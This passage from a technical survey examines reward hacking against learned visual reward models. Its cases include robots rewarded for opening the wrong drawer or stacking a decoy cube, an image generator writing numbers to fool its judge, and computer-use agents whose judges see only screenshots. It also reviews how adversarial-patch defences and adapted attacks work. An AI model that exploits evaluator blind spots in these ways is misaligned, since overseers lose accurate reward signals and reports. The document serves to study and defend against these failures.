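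With the nearly red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second position. The team therefore predicted problems when the decoy was there, and training in that setting raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, the preference favoured the target, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also fell from 18% to zero in a third setting, where the robot trained with both decoys. Task success reached at least 84% in the last two settings.

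The reward model was no better at identifying the red cube in the swapped layout, but its mistake happened to direct the robot towards the right answer. An engineer who had tested only that layout would have seen an almost ideal result.

The table gives the average scores for four of the nine settings in which the team applied the check.

| Setting | Wrong-object score | Score of runs it can replace | Wrong-object runs, before and after |
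|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | .95 | .79 | 14% to 26% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | 20% to 69% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | .19 | .27 | 14% to 16% |

The check predicted correctly in all nine settings. The team made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards, including the one in the first row. RoboReward gave real successes an average score of .95, the same as the wrong drawer, so its average scores did not separate the two.

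The check takes between 120 and 512 runs, far fewer than full training takes. Where no simulator can supply the labels, a person could label the runs by watching the videos. But someone has to think of a failure in advance to label it, so a robot that first finds a new kind of false success halfway through training could still pass the check.

Wan and colleagues suggest a different test, which uses a panel of reward models not involved in training to score the runs that the training model passed. If the panel rejected many of these runs, that would suggest the robot had learned to get high scores from one particular model. This test needs no labels, but it depends on the models making different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores to the wrong drawer, so either one could also give high scores to many of the false successes that a robot had learned from the other.

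### Putting the other objects back

Once a reward model fails the check, optimizing less strongly, such as by stopping early, only limits the damage. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also scored each run with the correct instruction and subtracted its score with an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but wrong-object failures still ranked above successes.

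The repair that worked changes the images the reward model receives. After each simulated run, the program copies the final state, returns every object in the copy that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again for the same Robometer model. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened the upper one, the upper drawer now appears as it did at the start, so the run looks like one in which nothing useful happened. A run that opened the middle drawer still shows that drawer open.

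With this re-rendered reward, the drawer policies improved by 14.1 points in simulation, and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9, close to the ground-truth results. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for policies trained with the original Robometer reward. Their success rates were about the same.

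In one control, rendering the final state again without moving anything did not prevent the problem, so the repair worked because it reset the objects. A second control, which withheld the reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful robots also nudge the neighbouring drawers.

The method needs a simulator that can copy the scene and move objects back, so it can't directly score a robot that trains in the real world. It also leaves the robot where it was, so an arm blocking the camera would still block it in the new pictures.

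### How far the drawer results reach

The full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tried on a real robot. Both scenes contained an object that made the mistake more likely. The rates therefore show that training can amplify this kind of failure, but they don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary robot training.

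The starting policies were also weak. In the main drawer experiment, more than two-thirds of the first runs were plain failures, which kept the average score at .32 and left plenty of room for wrong-object failures to become more common. Real successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61. If a robot already succeeded nearly every time, the average would be close to .64, and the formula predicts that wrong-object failures would become less common. In the second set of drawer experiments, wrong-object failures scored .70 and successes .63, so a better starting policy would not have removed the incentive there.

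In some smaller experiments, the false success had the highest scores. The team froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise for the drawer task. With one of two training algorithms, the selector concentrated on the sequences that scored highest under Robometer. Wrong-object failures came to dominate, and task success fell in both runs. An engineer who measured real success would have noticed the problem in these runs but not in the main experiment.

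### Occlusion, wrong objects and computed patterns

The known cases differ in what misled the evaluator.

| Case | Evaluator | False success | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated gripper, 2017 | Reward model fitted to people's choices | Gripper in front of the object | Occlusion |
| Fixed classifiers, 2018 and 2019 | Success classifier | Unknown | Unclear |
| Nut assembly, 2026 | Prompted vision-language model | Reward before the task is finished, as when the robot lifts the nut | Unfinished task |
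| Drawer, 2026 | Robometer and RoboReward | Upper drawer opened | Wrong object |
| Stacking, 2026 | Robometer | Decoy cube stacked | Wrong object |

None of these robots is known to have produced a computed pattern like the ones on the turtle or the eyeglass frames. *SERL* describes a risk, not an observed case, when it says that training can "potentially discover" adversarial states that fool a classifier.

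In the unclear cases, the robots that Singh and colleagues trained could have found an exact position of arm and object that exploited a quirk of the classifier, much as the search for sticker placements did with ordinary stickers. The robots could not print or paint anything, but they could move a mug, a cloth or a book. Moving the arm slightly and scoring the scene again would help to tell such a finely tuned arrangement from a cruder mistake, since a blocked view or a wrong drawer should still fool the classifier after a small change.

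The small number of cases is also only weak evidence that false successes are rare. Wan and colleagues call the study of how far a robot can be optimized against a learned reward "largely undeveloped". Developers report on their own reward models' resistance to exploitation, and the survey found no shared test for comparing them.

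## Have agents judged on generated pictures or screenshots learned to fool the judge?

An image generator trained to draw a given number of animals learned to write the number on the picture instead. An image generator chooses every pixel its judge receives, whereas the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer could only move things already in front of it.

In the notation *f(R(s,t))*, a computer-use agent chooses *s*, the content of the screen, and *R* is the program that takes the screenshot. For a model that writes web pages, *s* is the page and *R* is the browser that draws it. For an image generator, there is no *R* because the picture goes straight to the judge. These scenes are digital, but as with a physical scene, the judge receives an accurate picture and misreads it.

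### The generator that wrote the number

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. They treated each step as an action and gave a reward only for the finished picture. When the judge was a vision-language model, one round worked like this:

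1. The generator drew 256 pictures from short prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".
2. The vision-language model LLaVA wrote a short description of each picture.
3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared the description with the prompt. The more of the prompt the description covered, the higher the reward.
4. The program compared each reward with the running average for the same prompt and made the steps behind the better pictures more likely.

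The pictures came to match prompts about animals doing things much better. For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator wrote text in the pictures that loosely resembled the number. The published example shows eight turtles under the letters "sixx ttutttas".

If the lettering leads LLaVA to describe six turtles, the description matches the prompt and the picture scores well. People had carried out the same typographic attack on CLIP with handwritten notes, but here training produced it from scores alone.

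The published evidence is a single picture. Black and colleagues don't report how many pictures contained lettering, when it first appeared, or how LLaVA scored the same turtles without it. Still, the lettering resembles the number in the prompt and doesn't match the number of turtles below it, which points to the cause more clearly than a rising score would.

An image generator can also make far more attempts than a robot in the same time. These training runs took about four hours to reach 50,000 pictures. A robot would need about 17 days to make 50,000 attempts at 30 seconds each.

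Training improved the generator's results even on some prompts it had never satisfied before. It had never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. It learned from the other prompts, because training on any prompt adjusts the same weights. The formula in which an outcome's share stays at zero if it starts there doesn't account for this, because it treats outcomes as separate. A trick could spread the same way, so that lettering rewarded on turtle pictures later appears on bear pictures.

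Other changes in the pictures are harder to classify. Nearly all the pictures of animals doing things became more like cartoons, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown such scenes mostly as drawings, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator adapted to its judge without producing false successes, since the pictures did match their prompts better. In another experiment, the reward was the size of the compressed image file, and the generator ended up producing noise. Those scores were correct, because noise is hard to compress.

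A second evaluator can sometimes reveal a problem. In one run, the team trained the generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and scored its pictures with a separate model of aesthetic quality. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell within 25,000 pictures. The drop was a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the pictures had the right number of wolves.

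Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such failures. They looked through the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before its pictures began to deteriorate. This works when a person can easily see the fault, as with the misspelt text in the turtle pictures.

### Code that draws charts and web pages

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a picture of a chart or table into code that should reproduce the picture when run. One common reward, which compares the text of the code with a reference, gave 0.92 out of 1 to a table with wrong headings and numbers. Another, which compares the original and reproduced pictures using a vision network called DINO, gave more than 0.99 to a chart with errors in its colour scale, vertical axis and bubble positions. DINO learned to ignore small shifts that don't change a picture's subject, but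 in a chart a small shift changes the data.

When Liu and colleagues trained a model on either reward, the score rose quickly and then levelled off, which they call consistent with reward hacking. The levelling off is weak evidence of this, because a reward that already gives 0.99 to a flawed chart has little room to rise. In their own benchmark results, training on the DINO reward also led to real progress on charts, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 69.6 to 76.1, compared with 78.0 for the team's new reward. The results for tables are more consistent with reward hacking, since models trained on the older rewards did worse than the baseline.

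The new reward model, Visual-ERM, lists the differences between the two pictures and grades the severity of each. Code that produces a picture earns

*r = 1 + (1 − S/Sₘₐₓ)*

where *S* is the picture's total severity and *Sₘₐₓ* is the highest total in the batch. If three pictures have totals of 2, 5 and 10, their rewards are 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0. A person can check the listed differences, which is impossible with a bare similarity score. But a learned model produces the list, so training could still favour errors that it overlooks.

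*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to write web pages, using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge. The judge receives the user's request, the code and three screenshots, taken when the page has loaded and then one and two seconds later. If any required screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero. Without this rule, plausible-looking code might earn points even if it displayed nothing. During training, the share of pages that displayed properly rose from about 40% to about 80%. The rule ensures that there is a picture to judge, but it doesn't prevent a page that displays properly from misleading the judge.

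The models in this study gamed the reward in a different way. They could get feedback from the judge and revise a page, but some revisions scored lower than the original, so the team tried penalizing those. The models then revised less often, which avoided the penalty without improving any pages.

The team then began accepting a revision only if it scored higher than the best version so far, with up to ten attempts. The same fallible judge still assigned the scores. If each revision is no better than the original but has a 20% chance of scoring higher by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is accepted is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

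Li and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for most of the final evaluation. They also had five people compare one trained model with its original version on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained model did better on 50 tasks, worse on 20 and equally well on 30. This suggests the pages really improved, but it doesn't show how many pages the training judge overrated.

### What a screenshot leaves out

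A judge for a computer-use agent receives the task and a record of the run, and decides whether the agent completed the task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier designs. DigiRL's judge uses only the last screenshot, DistRL's uses the last screenshot and the last two actions, and WebRL's uses the last screenshot and all the actions. ZeroGUI's judge uses screenshots from every step but ignores what the agent wrote about its work.

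In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's run into a video with one frame per step. Their trained 8-billion-parameter judge was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

But even a complete video shows only what appeared on the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agent's observations, such as screenshots, from the computer's hidden state, which includes files, databases and the memory of running programs. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent must export a presentation to the desktop as an image file. The presentation window doesn't show whether the file exists or has the right content. Similarly, a screenshot of the media player VLC shows its current appearance, but not whether the agent saved a setting.

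If two runs end with the same screen but different files, a judge that sees only the final screenshot can't tell them apart. As with the painted aircraft decoys, the judge needs evidence beyond the image.

A screenshot can also fail to show a success. In another example from Shi and colleagues, an agent correctly changed a spreadsheet through the command line, but the open window still showed the old numbers. A judge using GPT-5.5 relied on the screenshot and rejected the run.

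### How often the judges are wrong

Shi and colleagues tested judges on 321 runs of desktop tasks. The judge had to check a file the agent produced in 192 runs and hidden settings in another 89. Only the other 40 involved tasks a judge could usually assess from the screen. The failures included unfinished work, missing files, wrong settings, and screens that looked right although the underlying state was wrong.

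The team compared its own Interactive Reward Agent (IRA), which can inspect files and settings as well as the record of the run, with four judges that use only the record. The team replayed the runs for each test, and the outcome sometimes changed, so the totals in the table vary slightly.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 0 of 150 (0%) | 170 of 171 (99.4%) | 47.0% |
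| ZeroGUI | 28 of 150 (18.7%) | 76 of 171 (44.4%) | 67.6% |
| DigiRL | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 61 of 171 (35.7%) | 78.5% |
| DistRL | 9 of 150 (6.0%) | 59 of 171 (34.5%) | 78.8% |
| IRA with Qwen3.6 | 16 of 164 (9.8%) | 32 of 157 (20.4%) | 85.0% |
| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 8 of 157 (5.1%) | 39 of 164 (23.8%) | 85.4% |
| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 8 of 169 (4.7%) | 34 of 152 (22.4%) | 86.9% |

Inspecting the computer made the judges more accurate mainly because they rejected fewer real successes. IRA with GPT-5.5 accepted 4.7% of failures, only slightly less than the 5.3% that DigiRL's judge accepted. An agent in training can exploit only the failures a judge accepts, so IRA's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it would be harder to exploit.

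The share of rewards given for failed runs also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 56% of the time, about 9% of the accepted runs are failures. If it succeeds 22% of the time, about 31% are. A weak agent at the start of training can therefore receive a large share of its rewards for failures, even from a fairly good judge.

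Cui and colleagues found this pattern when people checked the verdicts. According to the benchmark's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks and the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 22.4%. The table gives the share of accepted runs that had failed. Of the judges, only ProRe and the team's own VAGEN can interact with the computer after the run.

| Judge | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
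|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| DistRL | 12.3% | 26.3% |
| WebRL | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| ZeroGUI | 12.9% | 23.4% |
| ProRe | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| VAGEN | 6.0% | 11.5% |

All the judges in this test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may explain why WebRL's design did reasonably well here, though it rejected nearly everything in the test by Shi and colleagues.

The agent's own comments can also mislead a judge. Cui and colleagues tested a version of ZeroGUI's judge that also received the agent's text and actions. Its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.7% on runs by Claude but fell from 86.7% to 85.3% on runs by UI-TARS, whose comments contained more false statements. VAGEN therefore receives a summary of what the agent saw and did that leaves out the agent's plans and interpretations.

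Judges can also look worse than they are if the reference they are compared against is wrong. Most of these studies use a script written for each task to decide whether a run succeeded. Of the UI-TARS runs that VAGEN accepted, the scripts marked 38.1% as failures, but people marked only 11.5%, so many of the apparent false successes were real successes that the scripts had missed.

### Voting, retraining and looking inside

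One simple remedy is to ask the judge several times and reward the agent only if every answer is "success". If a judge accepts a failed run 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, requiring three "success" votes reduces this to 0.1%. But the rule also rejects more real successes. A judge that accepts 80% of them with a single vote would accept only 51% with three.

Voting removes random errors, but agents learn to exploit consistent ones. A screen that fools the judge 95% of the time would still pass a unanimous vote of three 86% of the time. Repeated votes are more useful when they are based on different evidence. Cui and colleagues found that majority voting helped VAGEN more than it helped the other judges, probably because VAGEN can check the same task in several ways.

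Another remedy is to train the judge on the kinds of mistakes agents make. Song and colleagues trained a judge on about 23,000 runs, most of them failures, by 30 agents on a desktop benchmark. They also paired recordings of successful work with plausible instructions for a different task. These pairs teach the judge to notice when an agent did the wrong thing, but are less likely to teach it to recognize a faked result, because the recorded work is genuine.

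The judge can also inspect the computer directly. VAGEN starts with the last screenshot and the summary, looks at earlier screenshots if these are not enough, and finally runs commands or operates the applications. IRA lists the conditions a finished task should meet, then checks each one with suitable tools. For a yes-or-no verdict, it counts the run as a success if more than 80% of the conditions hold. A run that misses one condition therefore passes if there are six conditions but fails if there are five.

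Inspection uses more tokens than looking at a screenshot. With GPT-5.5, IRA used a median of 14,900 tokens per run, compared with about 3,000 for a judge that saw only the first and last screenshots. Training requires a verdict on every run, so designers have a reason to limit how often the judge inspects.

### A judge that learns when to look

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. It writes a short list of checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the evidence is insufficient, a second model operates the computer to examine the unresolved points, in at most two rounds of up to 15 steps each. The team trained only the judge, using runs by four agents. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the benchmark scripts.

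| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

The training used only desktop tasks, so the gains on mobile and web tasks show that some of what the judge learned carries over. But the judge still disagreed with the scripts on more than a third of the web runs.

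The judge's own reward limits how often it looks. A correct verdict earns 1 without inspection and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 without inspection and 0.3 with it. If the judge has a probability *q* of being right without looking, its expected reward is

*q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7*

A conclusive inspection would earn the judge 0.7, so inspecting is worse for it whenever *q* is above 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. Skipping inspection in those cases saves money on ordinary runs but makes misleading ones easier to miss. The judge is less likely to inspect anything when a screen convincingly suggests that the task is done, as a screen arranged to fool it would.

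Wang and colleagues then used the judge to train an agent. The judge triggered an inspection in only 4.28% of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards depended only on the recorded actions and screenshots. The inspecting model also works through the graphical interface, so it still sees only what the applications display. But it can open a menu or file that the agent left closed, so the agent no longer fully controls what the judge sees.

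### Does training make false successes more common?

Wang and colleagues found that the agent trained on these verdicts did improve. According to the scripts, the number of tasks it solved at least once in four tries rose from 123 to 132 out of 280 (43.93% to 47.14%). An agent trained with the same judge before the judge itself was trained solved 128, so training the judge added four tasks.

Other studies also report real gains. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS on verdicts from several judges, and every judge raised its success rate from 22.4%. VAGEN raised it the most, to 34.3%. Shi and colleagues found that agents trained on script rewards succeeded in 34.9% of tasks, while those trained on IRA's rewards succeeded in 34.0%.

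These results show that the agents did not abandon the tasks in favour of fooling the judge, but false successes may still have become more common. Real and false successes can rise together, as they did for the robot with the drawers. Checking this would require counting false successes before and after training.

The VeriCUA results suggest, as a rough estimate, that the agent was rewarded for false successes on at least 13.6% of its training runs. During that training, the trained judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of runs. Its false-negative rate was 4.6%, and it left 0.4% unresolved. Unless some of its answers were unreadable, the remaining disagreements were cases in which it reported success and the script reported failure.

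The same calculation gives at least 10.3% for the untrained judge, so the published figures don't show that training the judge reduced false successes. The scripts may also have missed some real successes, as they did in the study by Cui and colleagues. Both figures are totals for a whole training run, so they can't show whether false successes became more common as the agent learned.

Even an increase would not show that the agent had learned to arrange the screen. The agent might be stopping more often before it saves a file, because the judge rarely notices. A clearer sign would be an action that changes what the judge sees without advancing the task, such as typing "export complete" into an open document. The image generator's lettering was this kind of change, because it added no turtles.

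The error rates measured by Shi and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues can't show whether agents have learned to fool the judge either, because both teams used runs by ready-made agents that had not trained against IRA or VAGEN. The false successes in those runs came from ordinary mistakes, so the rates could be higher for an agent that has had thousands of attempts to learn what a particular judge accepts.

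## Do defences against patches also protect a reward model?

An engineer who finds that an agent has learned to fool its reward model can try to harden the model. Most of the available defences come from research on printed patches. Wei and colleagues sort 47 papers on defences by where they act: 16 clean up the image before it reaches the model, 30 change the model or build a guarantee around it, and one checks the model's output. These defences were designed to stop a person who places a sticker in the scene, rather than a robot that practises against the defence for thousands of episodes.

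### Finding the patch and hiding it

A program can search an image for computed patterns and cover them, because they rarely look like ordinary surfaces. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) flattens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. NutNet uses a generative model of ordinary images to pick out regions that don't fit.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patch defences using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7%. NutNet raised this to 76.5%, with a low of 55.8% in its worst test. Zmask raised it to 56.7%, but its worst result was 6.4%.

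PAD had a good average, 76.1%, but took about 30 seconds per image. The drawer robot's fine-tuning lasted 5,040 episodes, and its reward model received eight frames from each, so PAD would have added about 14 days. In a test on photographs of 30 printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches. If a defence made this kind of mistake on images of a robot, it could erase the gripper or the object.

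Natural-looking patches are harder to find. Against one such kind, the detectors' average precision was 73.5% with or without SAC, a defence that locates patches by segmenting the image. But these patches did less harm than a conventional patch, which lowered average precision to 33.9% when no defence was used. Patches missing from the training data can also be hard to detect. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), one patch detector was right only 57–71% of the time on such patches.

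### Attacks computed with the defence in place

These figures depend on which patches the researchers tried. An attacker who knows about a defence *d* can maximize the error of *f(d(x))* instead of *f(x)*. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that this approach easily broke LGS and a second defence that searched for suspicious regions. Against LGS, the attacker can optimize for a smoother patch, much as earlier designers did so that their patterns would still work when blurred by a camera.

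Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with newer defences. The adapted attacks got past SAC easily but hardly affected PAD. The team attributes PAD's resistance to its large, complex model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. DIFFender also held up better than NutNet because it adds random noise that disturbs the attacker's optimization.

They found Jedi fairly resistant too. Jedi looks for areas with unusually unpredictable pixels, and a patch without that property loses much of its effect. But *SpaNN* (2025) describes an attack, adapted to a different defence, that reduced Jedi's detection of patches well below what Jedi's designers had reported for adapted attacks. Both results can hold if the patches that escape detection are also weaker, but they show how much a robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it.

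Testing a defence against particular patches can only give an upper limit on its robustness, because a better patch may exist. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) reports that its defence recovered the correct label for 94–96% of pictures that had fooled the undefended model, but that figure covers only patches that beat a model without the defence. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) warns that testing against particular patches can create a "false sense of security".

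An agent that trains on a defended reward model automatically adapts its attack to the defence, because its reward is *f(d(R(s,t)))* and training reinforces whatever gets past both the defence and the model. The agent needs no gradient through the defence, so the obstacle that protected PAD may matter much less. Random noise like DIFFender's would make the reward less consistent between episodes, but training averages over many episodes. This is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

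### Training on attacked pictures

Engineers can also leave the picture alone and train the model to cope with it. Adversarial training looks for weights *θ* that do well against the worst patch *p* for each picture:

*θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ max over p of J(f(x with p; θ), y) ]*

The training program computes harmful patches for the current model, adjusts the weights so that the model labels the patched pictures correctly, and repeats. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this to object detectors. It reports that training on patches also helped against adversarial textures that were not used in training, and that detection accuracy under one texture attack was 29.7% higher than with earlier defences.

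The defences protect only against attacks that resemble the ones in training. Adversarial clothing is hard to defend against because the pattern covers so much of the wearer. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in physical trials.

For a robot, the nearest equivalent to adversarial training is to retrain its success classifier on its own failures, as Singh and colleagues did using labels from a person. Someone has to label these examples because the correct label may change when a robot rearranges a scene. A patch on a stop sign doesn't change the correct label, so a program can make any number of attacked examples without help.

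### A guarantee from masking twice

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a stated size can change the answer for certain pictures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works with any image classifier:

1. The program hides one square area of the picture and records the classifier's label. It does this for every mask in a fixed set, chosen so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is.
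2. If all the labels agree, the program outputs that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask in the set in turn.
4. If all the labels for one of these masks agree, the program outputs that label.
5. If none of them passes, it outputs the majority label from step 1.

If the masks are *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, each mask must be at least *p + s − 1* pixels wide to guarantee that one of them covers the patch.

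Suppose a picture is one row of nine pixels and a patch is two pixels wide. Masks that start two pixels apart must be three pixels wide to cover every possible patch, and four of them are enough. The picture shows a failed task, and someone puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4 to get the label "success". Only mask B, which covers pixels 3 to 5, hides the whole patch. The table gives the first-round labels for two such patches. One fools the classifier unless mask B is applied, and the other fools it only when mask A is applied.

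| Mask | Pixels hidden | Strong patch | Weak patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | Success | Success |
| B | 3–5 | Failure | Failure |
| C | 5–7 | Success | Failure |
| D | 7–9 | Success | Failure |

With the strong patch, the first round gives three "success" labels and one "failure" label, which comes from mask B. The program then keeps B and adds each mask in turn. B has already removed the patch, so every label is "failure", and the program outputs "failure". With the weak patch, only mask A gives "success" in the first round. Adding B to A removes the patch and changes the label to "failure", so A's labels don't all agree. The program discards them and outputs the majority label, "failure".

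The defence works if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, none of the three exits can return a wrong label. A unanimous first round can't be wrong, because one mask removes the patch and gives the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement. If the majority is wrong, the mask that removes the patch is in the minority, and its correct label passes the second round and is returned.

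The proof holds for any pattern and regardless of what the attacker knows, so engineers don't need to test adapted attacks within the stated size. But checking the condition requires the correct label. Engineers can report the share of a labelled test set that passes, called certified accuracy, but they can't tell whether a new, unlabelled picture would pass. *MRCert* (2026) tries to extend certification to pictures that already carry a patch when they reach a system in use.

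### Certified accuracy since 2021

In 2021, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. It labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% with a patch covering about 8% of the picture, and to 20.5% with one covering a quarter. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On 500 pictures, the defence certified 63.2% against one 2% patch but 45.8% against two 1% patches.

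In 2025, *PatchDEMUX* still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for pictures with one label, and extended it to pictures with several. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the 2% patch on ImageNet with only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly *k* of them cover any patch, and when the labels disagree, it outputs a label that occurs exactly *k* times.

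Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the vote then gives the correct label. In the example above, *k* is 1, and with the weak patch "success" occurs exactly once, so the rule as described would output the wrong label. Until a proof covers such cases, the 75.5% figure is better treated as the team's claim than as a guarantee.

Certified detection is easier to achieve than recovering the correct label, because it only guarantees a warning when a patch would change the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy only 0.5–5.8% below clean accuracy on three image datasets. An attacker could disable a car's sign recognition by causing constant warnings. This matters less for a reward model, because an engineer can withhold the reward whenever there is a warning, which leaves the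 agent nothing to gain by causing one.

A defence that masks parts of an image can hide the details a classifier needs, and this weakness is likely to affect reward models too. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7–4.8% of signs with normally trained classifiers. A single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. For one classifier, masks at the edge caused an error rate of about 3%, while the four in the centre caused error rates of 50–59%.

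With 36 masks, a picture has to pass 666 combinations. If each combination independently had a 0.1% chance of causing an error, only 51% of pictures would pass them all. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on pictures hidden behind random pairs of the same masks, with extra training on the central masks. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for one classifier and 60.0% for the other, based on a single training run for each.

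The better classifier was right on 85.7% of pictures when tested with actual patches, all of them digital and computed against the undefended model. This test shows only that its accuracy against the best possible patch is at most 85.7%, but the certificate guarantees that it is at least 60.0%.

A reward can also depend on a small detail, such as whether a nut is on its peg. If one mask hides the nut, the classifier can't distinguish success from failure, and the picture gets no certificate.

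### Scenes outside the guarantee

The guarantee applies to two pictures that are identical outside one small square and have the same correct label. When a robot fools the reward model by opening the wrong drawer, the model misjudges a picture with no added square, so there is no correct judgement for the guarantee to protect.

Masking also doesn't help when a gripper is in front of an object, because hiding the gripper doesn't reveal what is behind it. Both failures also tend to change more of the image than a patch covering 2% of it.

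Printed words are a closer match for patch defences, because a label is a patch with readable content, but size is still a problem. The written instructions that Ling and colleagues tested worked well when the object filled 13% of the picture but mostly failed at 3%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is well below 50% at the sizes where the instructions worked best. An image generator has no size limit, since it can put lettering anywhere in the picture.

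PatchCleanser outputs a label, so to protect a reward model with it, an engineer would have to give up the graded score that helps a robot learn. Robot reward models also often judge several frames together. If a patch can appear in a different place in each of eight frames, the first round of masking alone needs 36⁸ combinations of masks, or about 2.8 trillion.

### More cameras and other sensors

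A second camera helps when a scene looks like success from one angle but failure from another. A side view, for example, would have shown a gap between the object and the gripper that only seemed to hold it. A second view also weakens flat patches, which work best when seen nearly head-on. In the printed tests by Zheng and colleagues, average precision was 30–50% lower within 30 degrees of straight ahead than at other angles. A texture computed for many viewpoints would lose less of its effect.

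The engineer also has to decide how to combine the scores from different cameras. If the reward model scores a false success 0.9 from one camera and 0.3 from the other, averaging gives 0.6, which may still be well above the score of a plain failure. Taking the lower score gives 0.3, but also penalizes real successes that one camera can't see well.

Extra cameras do little to stop a reward model from rewarding the opening of the wrong drawer, because the original camera already showed that drawer clearly. The model gives too little weight to the instruction, and more images of the open drawer don't correct that.

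A different kind of sensor helps only if it measures something the deception doesn't change. A depth sensor could show that the gripper is in front of the object, and printed colours would have little effect on it. But it would record the upper drawer as open, just as the camera does. A position sensor on the middle drawer would measure the outcome directly. With such a sensor on every object that matters, the engineer would have less need for a visual reward model.

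### Several reward models at once

An ensemble combines the scores of several models. As with repeated votes by one judge, this reduces random errors but not errors the models share.

Robometer and RoboReward share an error of this kind. In the scores that Luo and colleagues report for the drawer task, both models rate the wrong drawer above the average run, so any weighted average of the two would fail the same check that each model fails alone. An equal weighting would give about .78 for the wrong drawer and .56 for all runs. This is a calculation from published averages, not a training run with an ensemble, and it doesn't cover the rule of taking the lower score in each run.

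An ensemble is more promising against computed patterns, because even patches trained on several classifiers can fail on a new one. But if the new model helps set the reward, the agent trains against it too.

### A fixed defence and thousands of attempts

A defence may not hold up during training even if it catches most false successes. Suppose a robot produces a false success in 5% of episodes and the defence catches 95% of those false successes. Over 5,000 episodes, about 12 false successes would still earn the reward.

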